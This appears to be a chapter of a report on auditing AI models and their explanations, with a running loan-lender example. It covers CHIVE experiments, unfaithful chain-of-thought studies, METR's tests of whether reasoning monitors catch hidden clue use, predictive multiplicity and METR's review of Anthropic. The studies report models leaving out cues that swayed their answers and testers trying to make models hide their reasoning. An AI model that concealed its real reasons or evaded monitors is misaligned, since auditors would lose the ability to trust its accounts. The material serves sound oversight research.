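If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The explanation's precision is the share of such predictions that match the model's answers, excluding questions the explanation does not bear on. Its generality is one minus the average similarity between the questions it does bear on, so an explanation about all birds is more general than one about eagles.

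Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on questions with two possible answers, where random guessing would score 50%. In one case, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich was hard to find in Casablanca, explaining that people there rarely eat pork, but then answered that pork belly was not hard to find. Chen and colleagues found that precision did not correlate with how factually correct and logical people judged an explanation to be. An auditor therefore shouldn't rely on how sensible an explanation sounds.

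Measuring how well an explanation helps people predict a model's behavior suits auditors, who see a few hundred conversations and have to reach a conclusion about millions. An explanation that fits only the conversations they have read is of little use to them. But the measure doesn't assess whether the model's reason is acceptable, and two different internal mechanisms can lead to the same predictions. The score also depends on which changed inputs the tester picks and on what a reader could have predicted without the explanation, so a fair test has to compare predictions made with and without it.

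### An experiment on behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, ran such a comparison on behaviours that arose naturally. They found the behaviours with an automated pipeline called CHIVE, which has four steps:

1. It samples 30 responses from a target model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
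2. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, screens the responses for unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways and collects 30 new responses to each version, to find out which edits change the behaviour's rate.
4. A judge model verifies how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

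A user asked the model Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 responses.

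Other edits ruled out rival explanations. Gemma still made the mistake 93% of the time when given the function without the rest of the script, and 73% of the time when a comment explained what the two numbers did. With the names "upper" and "lower", the rate was 57%. The evidence that the names misled Gemma is therefore very strong, and collecting it required no access to the model's internals.

Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred. They labelled a claim true if the behaviour's rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed by at most 15, and discarded the cases in between. The wide gap makes it less likely that a claim is labelled true by chance. If a behaviour's real rate is 50% under both prompts, two batches of 30 responses will differ by more than 15 points about a quarter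 of the time, but almost never by 50.

A predictor model then read the original conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also question an activation oracle about Gemma's activations, or get descriptions from an NLA or features from an SAE. Each score below is the chance that the predictor rated a random true claim as more probable than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

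| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and with more tool calls. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings for the tools, also without success.

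### Why the tools did not help

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Among 479 true claims about Gemma, the NLA descriptions the predictor selected stated the cause for only three (0.6%). Reading the descriptions for every token would have raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the conversation.

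The tools did change the predictor's answers. With the NLA, Opus more often predicted that an edit would make no difference. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. An auditor who made the same shift would miss more real causes.

In one failure, a user asked what goals video streamers set, and Gemma looked up the channel of xqc, a streamer the user had not mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. But the NLA descriptions near the name were about famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had thought of a famous streamer and that the default was irrelevant.

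These results are much worse than those from auditing games and AuditBench, where similar tools sometimes helped a lot. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour shows up as content that doesn't belong in the conversation, such as a secret word that nobody has mentioned. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so finding it in the activations is unsurprising. The results are some of the best evidence so far that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to real audits.

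They also question how much the tools help auditors come up with ideas. They gave two older Claude models descriptions of four behaviours that earlier researchers had explained using NLAs, including Claude Opus 4.6's habit of answering English questions in Russian. For every behaviour, each model's first three guesses included the published cause at least 60% of the time. This doesn't weaken the evidence in the training data for what caused the Russian answers, but an auditor might have thought to look there without an NLA.

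### What reading cannot replace

The predictors had read-only access, so they could not edit the prompt or alter the activations, because doing either would have amounted to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. This rule excludes some of the most convincing uses of interpretability tools, such as switching SAE features on and off to see whether a model still adds chocolate to a recipe. It also means nobody knows the highest achievable score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

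Karvonen and colleagues also note that all three tools read activations, and that a method that traced the model's parameters or circuits might reveal more. Their main results cover only behaviours with a fairly concrete cause that a clean edit can isolate, although the tools did no better when the researchers added the excluded cases back.

Running the experiment was more informative than reading a description of Gemma's activations because the experiment measured whether the words "max" and "min" caused the mistake. A description might show that Gemma's activations represented those words, but it would show this whether or not they caused the mistake. The experiments are also cheap, at about $1.90 per investigation for the investigator and judge models, plus the cost of running the target model. The lender's auditor could use the same method to find which details in a customer's message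 make the chatbot recommend an expensive loan.

Auditors can't test every explanation by editing the prompt. If an auditor suspects that a model behaved well because it recognised a test, no single edit removes only that recognition. Karvonen and colleagues accept that their evaluation is only a proxy for these cases, where the tools would be most valuable. Still, a tool deserves less trust in these cases if it fails to identify causes that experiments can check.

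### Planted hints and written reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor who can read it may find a reason for the answer in plain English, without special tools. Researchers test whether this reasoning is faithful by planting a hint and checking whether the model mentions it.

In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". They kept only the cases in which the cue switched the model's answer to the one the cue suggested. Another model then judged whether the written reasoning described the cue's influence. Repeating the cue alone did not count.

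DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained to reason at length, described the professor's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. But R1's rate fell to 34% when the cue was a long argument for one option, and to 25% when it was a black square that marked the right answer in earlier examples. When the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", all the models' rates were near zero. An auditor who tested only the professor's opinion would trust R1's reasoning far too much.

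*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated this kind of test on 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. The models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that influenced their answers, and the rate depended more on model family and training method than on size. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a customer of the lender who saw only the chatbot's reply would miss most of the acknowledgements. These rates are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

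*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. CHIVE found an example when its target, Qwen3-8B, had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model's stated reason for picking *Phineas and Ferb* was that the show was a big hit. But the model picked it in all 30 responses when the show came first in the list, and in only four when it came last.

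*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study for the lender. It looked for factors that affect a language model's decisions on loans, job applications and university admissions but its reasoning doesn't cite. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests factors that might matter. The study's software then creates pairs of applications that differ in one factor, and tests whether the decisions differ more often in one direction than chance would explain. The software reports a factor only if the reasoning cites that factor in at most 30% of the pairs with different decisions.

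Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application linked the applicant to a minority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model described the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. An auditor who read each account separately might find both reasonable, and the inconsistency appeared only when the two were compared.

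### Training models to report causes

If models often leave out what influenced them, developers could train them to include it. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model's written reasoning when it helps a second model predict what the first would have answered without a cue, such as the user's opinion. The reasoning has to mention the cue if it changed the answer, and must not attribute the answer to the cue if it didn't. The training does not discourage the model from following the cue. After training, one model wrote in its reasoning that it was changing its answer to match the user's opinion.

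On a set of logic questions, the share of influential cues that the second model could detect rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Across their experiments, Hase and Potts report a gain of 35 points on planted cues but only 2 points on more general changes to the questions. Training also barely helped with cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. The lender could therefore train its chatbot to mention the influences on an auditor's list without making it much more likely to mention others.

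Another difficulty is that training can change the behaviour that the model is learning to describe. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tested how accurate the training examples must be for explanations to follow these changes. Qwen3-8B's explanations did so when at least 70% of the examples matched its changed behaviour, but not when only 60% did. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models struggled to state an influential factor when explaining their decisions, even when they had correctly identified it.

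Training on CHIVE's data produced better results on a narrower task. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour. Both improved substantially, including on planted hints and simulated safety tests they had not been trained on. On most of these tests, they did about as well as Opus 4.8 when it read the same conversations.

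The improvement was uneven, however. When users added their own opinion to a moral question, the smaller model originally predicted in every case that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the verdict did change and 9% of those where it didn't. The larger model originally never predicted a change, and after training it did so in only 11% of the cases where the verdict changed and in none of the others.

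The researchers found no sign that a model is better placed than an outsider to report on itself. A different model trained on the same data about the target predicted the target's behaviour just as well. An auditor should therefore treat such self-reports as informed predictions rather than first-hand accounts. Training the models to give full explanations in words worked less well. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confidently worded and often wrong.

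Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic about explanations from models without special training. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements about cases such as a patient's risk of heart disease, and tested whether the models' explanations helped others predict their answers on similar cases. They measure the benefit as

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

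If a predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation removed 30% of the errors. The measured reductions ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, which Mayne and colleagues take as a sign of self-knowledge.

But 5–15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it would not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

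These findings probably differ from CHIVE's because the tasks were different. Mayne and colleagues used short records with a few standard features, while CHIVE looked for odd behaviour in long, varied conversations. The results from Mayne and colleagues are therefore a better guide to a language model that scores loan applications than to the lender's chatbot.

### When a task requires written reasoning

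Hint experiments may make written reasoning look less useful than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching it for particular words can mislead. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* adds that most planted hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing out any reasoning. If a model can't carry out a task without written reasoning, that reasoning is much more likely to reveal what the model is doing.

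METR tested this with maths problems that the models could not solve, each with a clue to the answer. Some clues required a calculation that the models could not do without writing out the steps. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. Another model, reading only the problem, the reasoning and the answer, detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It detected the use of easy clues about as well, even though the reasoning often failed to acknowledge them.

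These rates are far better than any of the internals-reading tools achieved on AuditBench, though the tasks are very different. A detector with these rates would still raise many false alarms when looking for a rare behaviour. If a chatbot deliberately steered users towards expensive loans in 20 of every 1,000 conversations, the detector would catch nearly all 20 but would also flag about 37 innocent conversations.

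METR had to instruct the models to use the clues, which may have made the models easier to catch. The runs with and without clues also involved different problems, so detection may have been easier than it would be in an audit. Professional testers spent 119 hours on prompts meant to make the models hide their reasoning. They did not succeed for hard clues, but training the models to hide it might still work.

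The argument is persuasive for behaviour that takes planning, such as sabotaging software over many steps. METR accepts that it does not extend to simple behaviour, such as taking protected traits into account when reviewing a résumé. Claude Sonnet 4's preference for loan applicants from minority religions is the same kind of behaviour, and the auditor would need paired applications to find it.

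## Whether a finished model can show how it was built

Loan applications that differ only in the applicant's religion can show that a language model favours applicants from minority religions, but not how its developers ended up with such a model. They might have trained it on skewed examples, overcorrected for an earlier bias, or never tested for religious bias. An explanation of the finished model doesn't show which of these happened either, because different development histories can lead to the same model.

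### One formula, several histories

Suppose three lenders all use the formula 2 × income + savings + postcode rating, with a cut-off of 10. The first fitted it to 20,000 past loans and tested it once on data it had set aside. The second tried 20 formulas and kept the one that did best on its test data. The third copied the formula from a rival. An auditor who computes attributions, counterfactuals or anchors with the same settings will get identical results for all three, because they depend only on the formula and the auditor's settings, such as the baseline.

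The history can affect the explanation only by affecting the model:

history → model → explanation

For any given model, therefore,

P(explanation | model, careful lender) = P(explanation | model, careless lender)

An auditor who already knows the whole model learns nothing more from an explanation about how careful the lender was. If the model is too large to read, an explanation can still help by revealing faults, which are probably more common in models built by careless developers. But no explanation method can provide more information about the model's history than the model itself contains.

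An explanation of the second lender's chosen formula would look the same if the lender had never tried the other 19, but trying them can inflate the chosen formula's measured accuracy. Suppose all 20 formulas have a true accuracy of 75%, and the lender compares them on the same 400 applicants. By chance, their measured accuracies will vary with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. If the formulas' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 79% on average. It would probably score about 75% on new applicants, but the auditor couldn't tell whether the drop came from repeated testing or from a change in who applies.

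Careful work can also produce a flawed model. If the first lender's test catches 95% of models with an unacceptable gap in approval rates, one in 20 of those models will still pass. An auditor who later found the gap might wrongly assume that nobody had looked for it.

### Clues about development

Some faults point to mistakes in development. Suppose an attribution shows that a lender's model relies mainly on how many letters the lender has sent each customer. Lenders send many of their letters after missed payments, so the developers have probably given the model information that reveals the outcome and won't exist when somebody applies, a mistake called label leakage. The test data would have the same leak, so accuracy would look excellent.

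A large weight on the application number might mean that the developers merged files from two sources and the model learned to tell the sources apart, as with the COVID-19 X-rays. A large weight on age would show that the developers had allowed an input they might struggle to justify. In each case, the auditor can check the records for something specific, such as when staff entered the letter counts.

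Other questions about development have no answer in the model at all.

| Question | Why the model can't answer it | Record that might |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many models did the developers discard? | The final parameters don't include the discarded ones | Log of experiments |
| How often did they use the test data? | Testing a model doesn't change it | Log of tests |
| Did customers agree to this use of their data? | The same figures train the same model either way | Consent forms and contracts |
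| Who approved the postcode rating? | Approval is a fact about the company | Signed minutes |

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Developers can often choose between models that are about equally accurate. When such models give different decisions about particular people, researchers call it predictive multiplicity. Suppose the lender compares its usual formula with another, also with a cut-off of 10:

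Formula A: 2 × income + savings + postcode rating

Formula B: 2 × income + 2 × savings

It checks both against four people who borrowed under an older system.

| Person (income, savings, postcode) | What happened | Formula A | Formula B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (5, 3, 3) | Repaid | 16, approve | 16, approve |
| (2, 1, 1) | Defaulted | 6, refuse | 6, refuse |
| (3, 3, 0) | Repaid | 9, refuse | 12, approve |
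| (4, 0, 3) | Repaid | 11, approve | 8, refuse |
| New applicant (3, 2, 0) | Not yet known | 8, refuse | 10, approve |

Each formula is right about three of the four borrowers, but the new applicant gets a loan only under formula B. An explanation of formula A could correctly show that the postcode rating counted against this applicant. It would not show that formula B existed, whether the lender considered it, or why the lender preferred A.

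According to *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), Marx, Calmon and Ustun proposed two measures of this problem in 2020. Discrepancy is the share of decisions that change when one rival model replaces the original. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one rival would change the decision. Both are 50% for the four past borrowers, because formula B changes two decisions. If a third model is also right about three borrowers but disagrees with formula A about the first and third, its discrepancy is also 50%. But adding it raises ambiguity to 75%, because three of the four borrowers now have a rival model that would change their decision.

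Chou and colleagues measured something close to ambiguity on four public datasets. For each dataset, they ran an ordinary search and took the model with the lowest error as the reference, as a developer with no stake in the result might. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. They then trained a few thousand alternatives and kept those with an error no more than 1% above the reference model's. If the reference model scored 0.200, for example, an alternative could score up to 0.202.

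| Dataset | People | Alternatives within 1% | People with an opposite decision available | After further checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 1,899 | 56 | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 563 | 275 | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Adult (income) | 9,761 | 90 | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| German credit | 200 | 26 | 48.5% | 35.0% |

The further checks covered how well the models ranked people, how closely their predicted probabilities matched actual rates and, where the data recorded groups, whether the models treated groups less equally. These checks reduced the problem but did not remove it.

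The prediction for 38.4% of the COMPAS defendants depended on which model was chosen, and accuracy gave little reason to prefer one model over another. These predictions were not necessarily wrong, because the opposite prediction could be the mistaken one. The results come from tabular data, and Chou and colleagues note that language models may behave differently.

Choosing among equally accurate models can be good practice, since a developer may be able to pick a fairer one. But a developer with a stake in a particular decision could instead pick a model that produces it, and the final code and data may contain no evidence of the selection.

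Data on outcomes can't always settle the disagreement afterwards. An algorithm called Reconcile takes two models that disagree, uses observed outcomes to correct whichever is further off, and repeats this until they mostly agree. Chou and colleagues tried it on the COMPAS data, pairing a reference model with a second model. When they picked the second model at random, an average of 7.5% of defendants ended up with the opposite of the reference model's decision. The share was 31% when they picked, for each defendant, a second model that disagreed with the reference model. An auditor using Reconcile would still need to know how the two models were chosen.

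### What the rules require

Chou and colleagues also reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, which they grouped into ten settings such as credit scoring, hiring, insurance and forensic DNA analysis. They used a language model to help find the documents, then checked them by hand. The rules in all ten settings required some form of documentation. In most settings, regulators or courts could ask to test the model, and the rules in most settings allowed requests or orders for training data or source code. Only one item on their list, an Idaho law on bail and sentencing tools, guarantees access to both the model and its training data.

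None of the settings required developers to register their plans in advance, although some researchers choose to do so for a study. The EU AI Act requires test thresholds to be set beforehand, but not the number of attempts. If an unsound model has a 5% chance of passing, a lender that tries 20 such models has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the results are independent.

### Documents, dated versions and reruns

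The most common process evidence is documentation of datasets and models, for which researchers have proposed standard forms such as datasheets and model cards. A completed form proves only what the developers claim to have done, but a specific claim is still valuable because somebody can check it. An auditor could check the lender's claim that "we tested the postcode rating on 5,000 loans in March", but could hardly check "we tested all inputs appropriately". *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between information that developers disclose and evidence that auditors obtain by examining the system. Auditors who have only the disclosures must trust that the developers recorded everything correctly.

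Versioned records, which are dated copies of the data, code and model, can prove which model refused an applicant in March, even if the lender replaced it in June. Chou and colleagues recommend them for models that developers update often, so that a company can't answer a complaint about an old decision with a new model. Since anyone can change the date on a file, the lender could send an outside body a digital fingerprint of each copy, a short code that would no longer match if the file changed. A log of experiments is less conclusive, because it can show that the recorded experiments took place but not that nobody ran others on a different computer.

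The records also have to be detailed enough to use, which can conflict with privacy. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of models that predict reoffending and healthcare coverage. Common ways of reducing or anonymising individual records could make estimates of differences between groups unreliable, even though making these estimates is one of the simplest tasks in an audit. A small sample alone can make estimates unreliable. If the lender kept only 40 records from a group with a 50% approval rate, an estimate of that rate would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. With 400 records, it would be about 5.

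An auditor who has the training data, code and random seeds can rerun the training. If the result matches the model in use, the match proves that the disclosed materials can produce that model, and is good evidence that nobody altered it afterwards without disclosing the change. But the rerun reproduces only the version the lender kept, not any versions it discarded.

### Plans fixed in advance

Registering a plan before training, known as pre-registration, leaves the developer less free to choose a convenient model afterwards. US regulators already require companies to register their statistical analyses for drug trials. The lender could likewise register its data, its candidate inputs, the 20 formulas it would try and the rule for choosing between them. An auditor with the data and code could then run all 20 formulas and check that the lender was using the one the rule selects.

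A vague plan helps little, because almost any model would satisfy a promise to "select a suitable formula". A lender that has already explored its data could also write the plan around a result it likes. The auditor can guard against this by holding back test data that the lender has never seen. Chou and colleagues think pre-registration is cheap and simple for a single analysis, such as expert evidence in a trial. They consider it less suitable for products that change constantly, because even the developer's objectives may shift unpredictably.

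Joshua Kroll made a related proposal, "procedural regularity", in the 2015 thesis *Accountable Algorithms*. As Chou and colleagues describe it, developers would have to commit to their development procedure before any training or evaluation. A cryptographic commitment, like the one ExpProof uses for a model's parameters, would let the lender keep its plan secret at first but prevent it from changing the plan. The auditor could later establish that the lender had followed its own rules. The rules could still be bad, since a lender that committed in January to using an untested postcode rating could follow its procedure perfectly.

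### Proof of training

Proof of training is meant for developers who can't share their data or whose training runs are too expensive to repeat. In a statistical version, the developer saves the model's parameters at intervals during training, and the auditor repeats a random sample of the stretches between saves. If a tenth of the stretches were fake, an auditor who repeated 30 of them would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. This takes less computation than repeating the whole run, but the auditor still needs the data for the sampled stretches.

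A cryptographic version can keep the data secret. The developer commits to a dataset and a model, then supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the stated training procedure produces that model from that dataset. ExpProof produces similar proofs about explanations, but here the proof must cover the whole training run.

Chou and colleagues point out that both versions certify only that the training computation is possible, and that the developer still supplies the data, the details of the run and the model. A lender could provide a valid proof for a model it had trained on inaccurate records. The proof also wouldn't show whether customers had consented, or how many other models the lender had trained.

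### Two pilot audits

Benbouzid and colleagues describe two audits that relied mainly on development records. One examined a system that recommends settings for a safety component, which engineers had previously calibrated by hand. The auditors worked with the product owner, the lead machine learning developer and the lead interface designer. For each development stage they covered, they examined the documentation and who was responsible for what.

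The auditors found that nobody logged which of the recommended settings the engineers chose, so nobody could tell whether the engineers relied on the system too heavily. An explanation of the model would not have revealed this. The auditors also asked for written thresholds for acceptable performance. The system was close to going on sale, and some of the data and models from its development were no longer accessible, so the auditors couldn't check those stages.

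The other audit covered the vision system of GARMI, a robot for helping elderly people. It came too early, because the project had not yet produced enough records about its data and models to audit, but the auditors could at least tell the team what to start recording. Benbouzid and colleagues conclude that auditors should get involved early in development and check whether a system is auditable before they plan an audit.

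The organisations belonged to the same consortium as the auditors and had little reason to hide anything. A lender under investigation might be less helpful. The pilots also didn't measure whether the records led auditors to faults they would otherwise have missed.

### Evidentiary rights

Rejected applicants usually get much less information than auditors do. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) argues that the law concentrates on giving people explanations when they also need evidence. An applicant told that a lender refused her for "insufficient credit history" can't verify the assessment or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Stewart proposes "evidentiary rights" that would let people obtain such evidence without first going to court.

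The argument draws on 168 legal cases about automated decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had reached an outcome. People with at least some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 cases (93%), while people with none succeeded in one of 11 (9%). Stewart says this gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach the courts, and does not claim that access causes success.

The way Stewart classified cases may widen the gap further. In borderline cases, Stewart counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with strong cases are more likely to manage. Even with full scrutiny of the algorithms, all six cases against online platforms failed, because US law shielded the platforms from liability.

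Individual cases support the proposal better than the percentages do. In 2023, iTutorGroup settled with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission for $365,000. The commission could compare results across applicants, which let it show that the company's hiring software filtered out those over 55. An explanation given to one applicant would probably not have revealed that pattern.

Stewart also wants people to be able to change their own details, resubmit them and see whether the decision changes. The rejected loan applicant could raise the postcode rating from 0 to 2, see the refusal become an approval, and use the result in an appeal. The applicant could do this without seeing the lender's formula or trusting its explanation.

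This right would provide evidence about how the model behaves, but not about whether the lender tested the postcode rating before using it. To check that, the applicant or a representative would need a right to dated records. They would also need those records for the resubmission test if the lender had changed its model since the refusal.

### METR's checks on Anthropic

METR has used internal data, rather than explanations of models, to check claims about development at Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had cited a survey of staff who used the model. METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as negative, and that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence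 that emerged later.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR's list of what Anthropic provided, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes training metrics, computing use, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts and staff interviews. METR had this access from 12 August to 29 October, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

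Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026.

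Mowshowitz notes that the scores of released models alone could fit a single jump in capability followed by progress at the old rate, but that this reading fails once the internal models are included. Even a perfect explanation of how a released model works would not show how much AI helped to build it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compares a public document with its private version. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's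 early warning threshold. An auditor with only the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to 2.

Readers of the November assessment are in a similar position, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted material. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI.

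Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend but must largely trust METR's account of what caused it. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Under the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling, a company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a regulator or court. A similar arrangement would let a second evaluator test METR's 80% estimate without giving Anthropic's competitors the evidence behind it.

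## Whether explanations go with good outcomes

Suppose the lender's development records are complete and its explanations are faithful. None of the explanations includes ethnicity, because it is not an input to the model. The auditor then counts decisions for applicants who have stated their ethnicity, and finds that the lender approved 600 of 1,000 in group A and 360 of 1,000 in group B.

### From a disparity to its cause

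The impact ratio is the lower approval rate divided by the higher one, here 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60. New York's Local Law 144 makes employers publish ratios like this. US agencies that enforce employment law use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.80 suggests that a selection method may be harming a group. The rule concerns hiring, so it is only a benchmark for a lender.

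Chance can't plausibly explain the lender's ratio. With 1,000 applicants in each group, random variation would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 percentage points, and this gap is 24. (With ten applicants in each group, six approvals against four would give a ratio of 0.67, but chance could easily produce that.) The ratio doesn't show what caused the gap or whether the lender can justify it. A ratio above 0.80 doesn't rule out a problem either. If the lender approved 96% of group A and 90% of group B, the ratio would be 0.94, but it would refuse people in group B two and a half times as often.

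An explanation is useful here. Suppose attributions for the refused applicants in group B repeatedly show the postcode rating lowering their scores. The auditor sorts all 2,000 applicants to see how much this matters. For simplicity, every applicant has savings of 2 and a postcode rating of 0 or 3. The formula is still 2 × income + savings + postcode rating, with a cut-off of 10.

| Applicants | Group A | Group B | Decision |
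| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income 4, any area | 300 | 260 | Approve |
| Income 3, area rated 3 | 300 | 100 | Approve |
| Income 3, area rated 0 | 100 | 300 | Refuse |
| Income 2, any area | 300 | 340 | Refuse |

The rating changes the decision only for people with an income of 3, and they account for 200 of the 240 missing approvals. Income accounts for the other 40. If the lender dropped the rating and lowered the cut-off to 8, it would approve 700 people in group A and 660 in group B, a ratio of 0.94.

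The lender might still have a defence. EU law permits a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group if the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*). The lender would need to show at least that people from areas rated 0 default more often than people elsewhere with the same income and savings. Its recent records can't show this for applicants with an income of 3, because it refused all such applicants from areas rated 0. It would need records of older loans, or to lend to a random sample of the people it now turns away.

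The zero attribution for ethnicity was correct throughout, but it was unrelated to the gap. An explanation also doesn't show how accurate a model is. An explanation that the score depends mostly on income would be the same whether 3% or 30% of borrowers defaulted.

### A simple rule for checking students

Students in the Netherlands who live away from their parents can get a larger grant. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch Education Executive Agency (DUO) used a risk score to help decide whose address to check. According to Cursor's *SP calls for DUO checks to be paused*, DUO initially made the argument that the lender might make, saying that origin played no role in detection because the algorithm did not include it.

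The algorithm was a short rule that anyone could have followed. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024), it gave each student between 0 and 180 points. Younger students and those living closer to their parents scored higher. The rule also weighted education, at 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational training, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. DUO staff then chose students for home visits based on the scores and further criteria, such as whether the student lived with a relative. The developers had relied on "experiences" and "common sense", and DUO never evaluated the system.

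The problem was discovered by looking at outcomes. Journalists asked 32 lawyers about the students they had represented against DUO, and 367 of the 376 students had a migration background. The education minister halted the system in June 2023 and told DUO to select students at random instead. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used group statistics from the national statistics office to examine nearly 250,000 students who were receiving the grant in 2014. The table compares students with a non-European migration background with students of Dutch origin.

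| Event | How many times as likely |
| --- | --- |
| The algorithm rated the student high risk | 2.0 |
| Staff selected the student for a home visit | 6.2 |
| Staff selected the student, among those rated high risk | 5.5 |
| Staff selected the student, among those rated low risk | 1.8 |
| The student had a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 |

Much of the disparity arose after the algorithm had assigned risk scores, so even a perfect explanation of the scores would not have covered that part. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. It suggested that the working instructions could have caused that part of the disparity, for example by exempting student housing from visits, but it did not investigate this.

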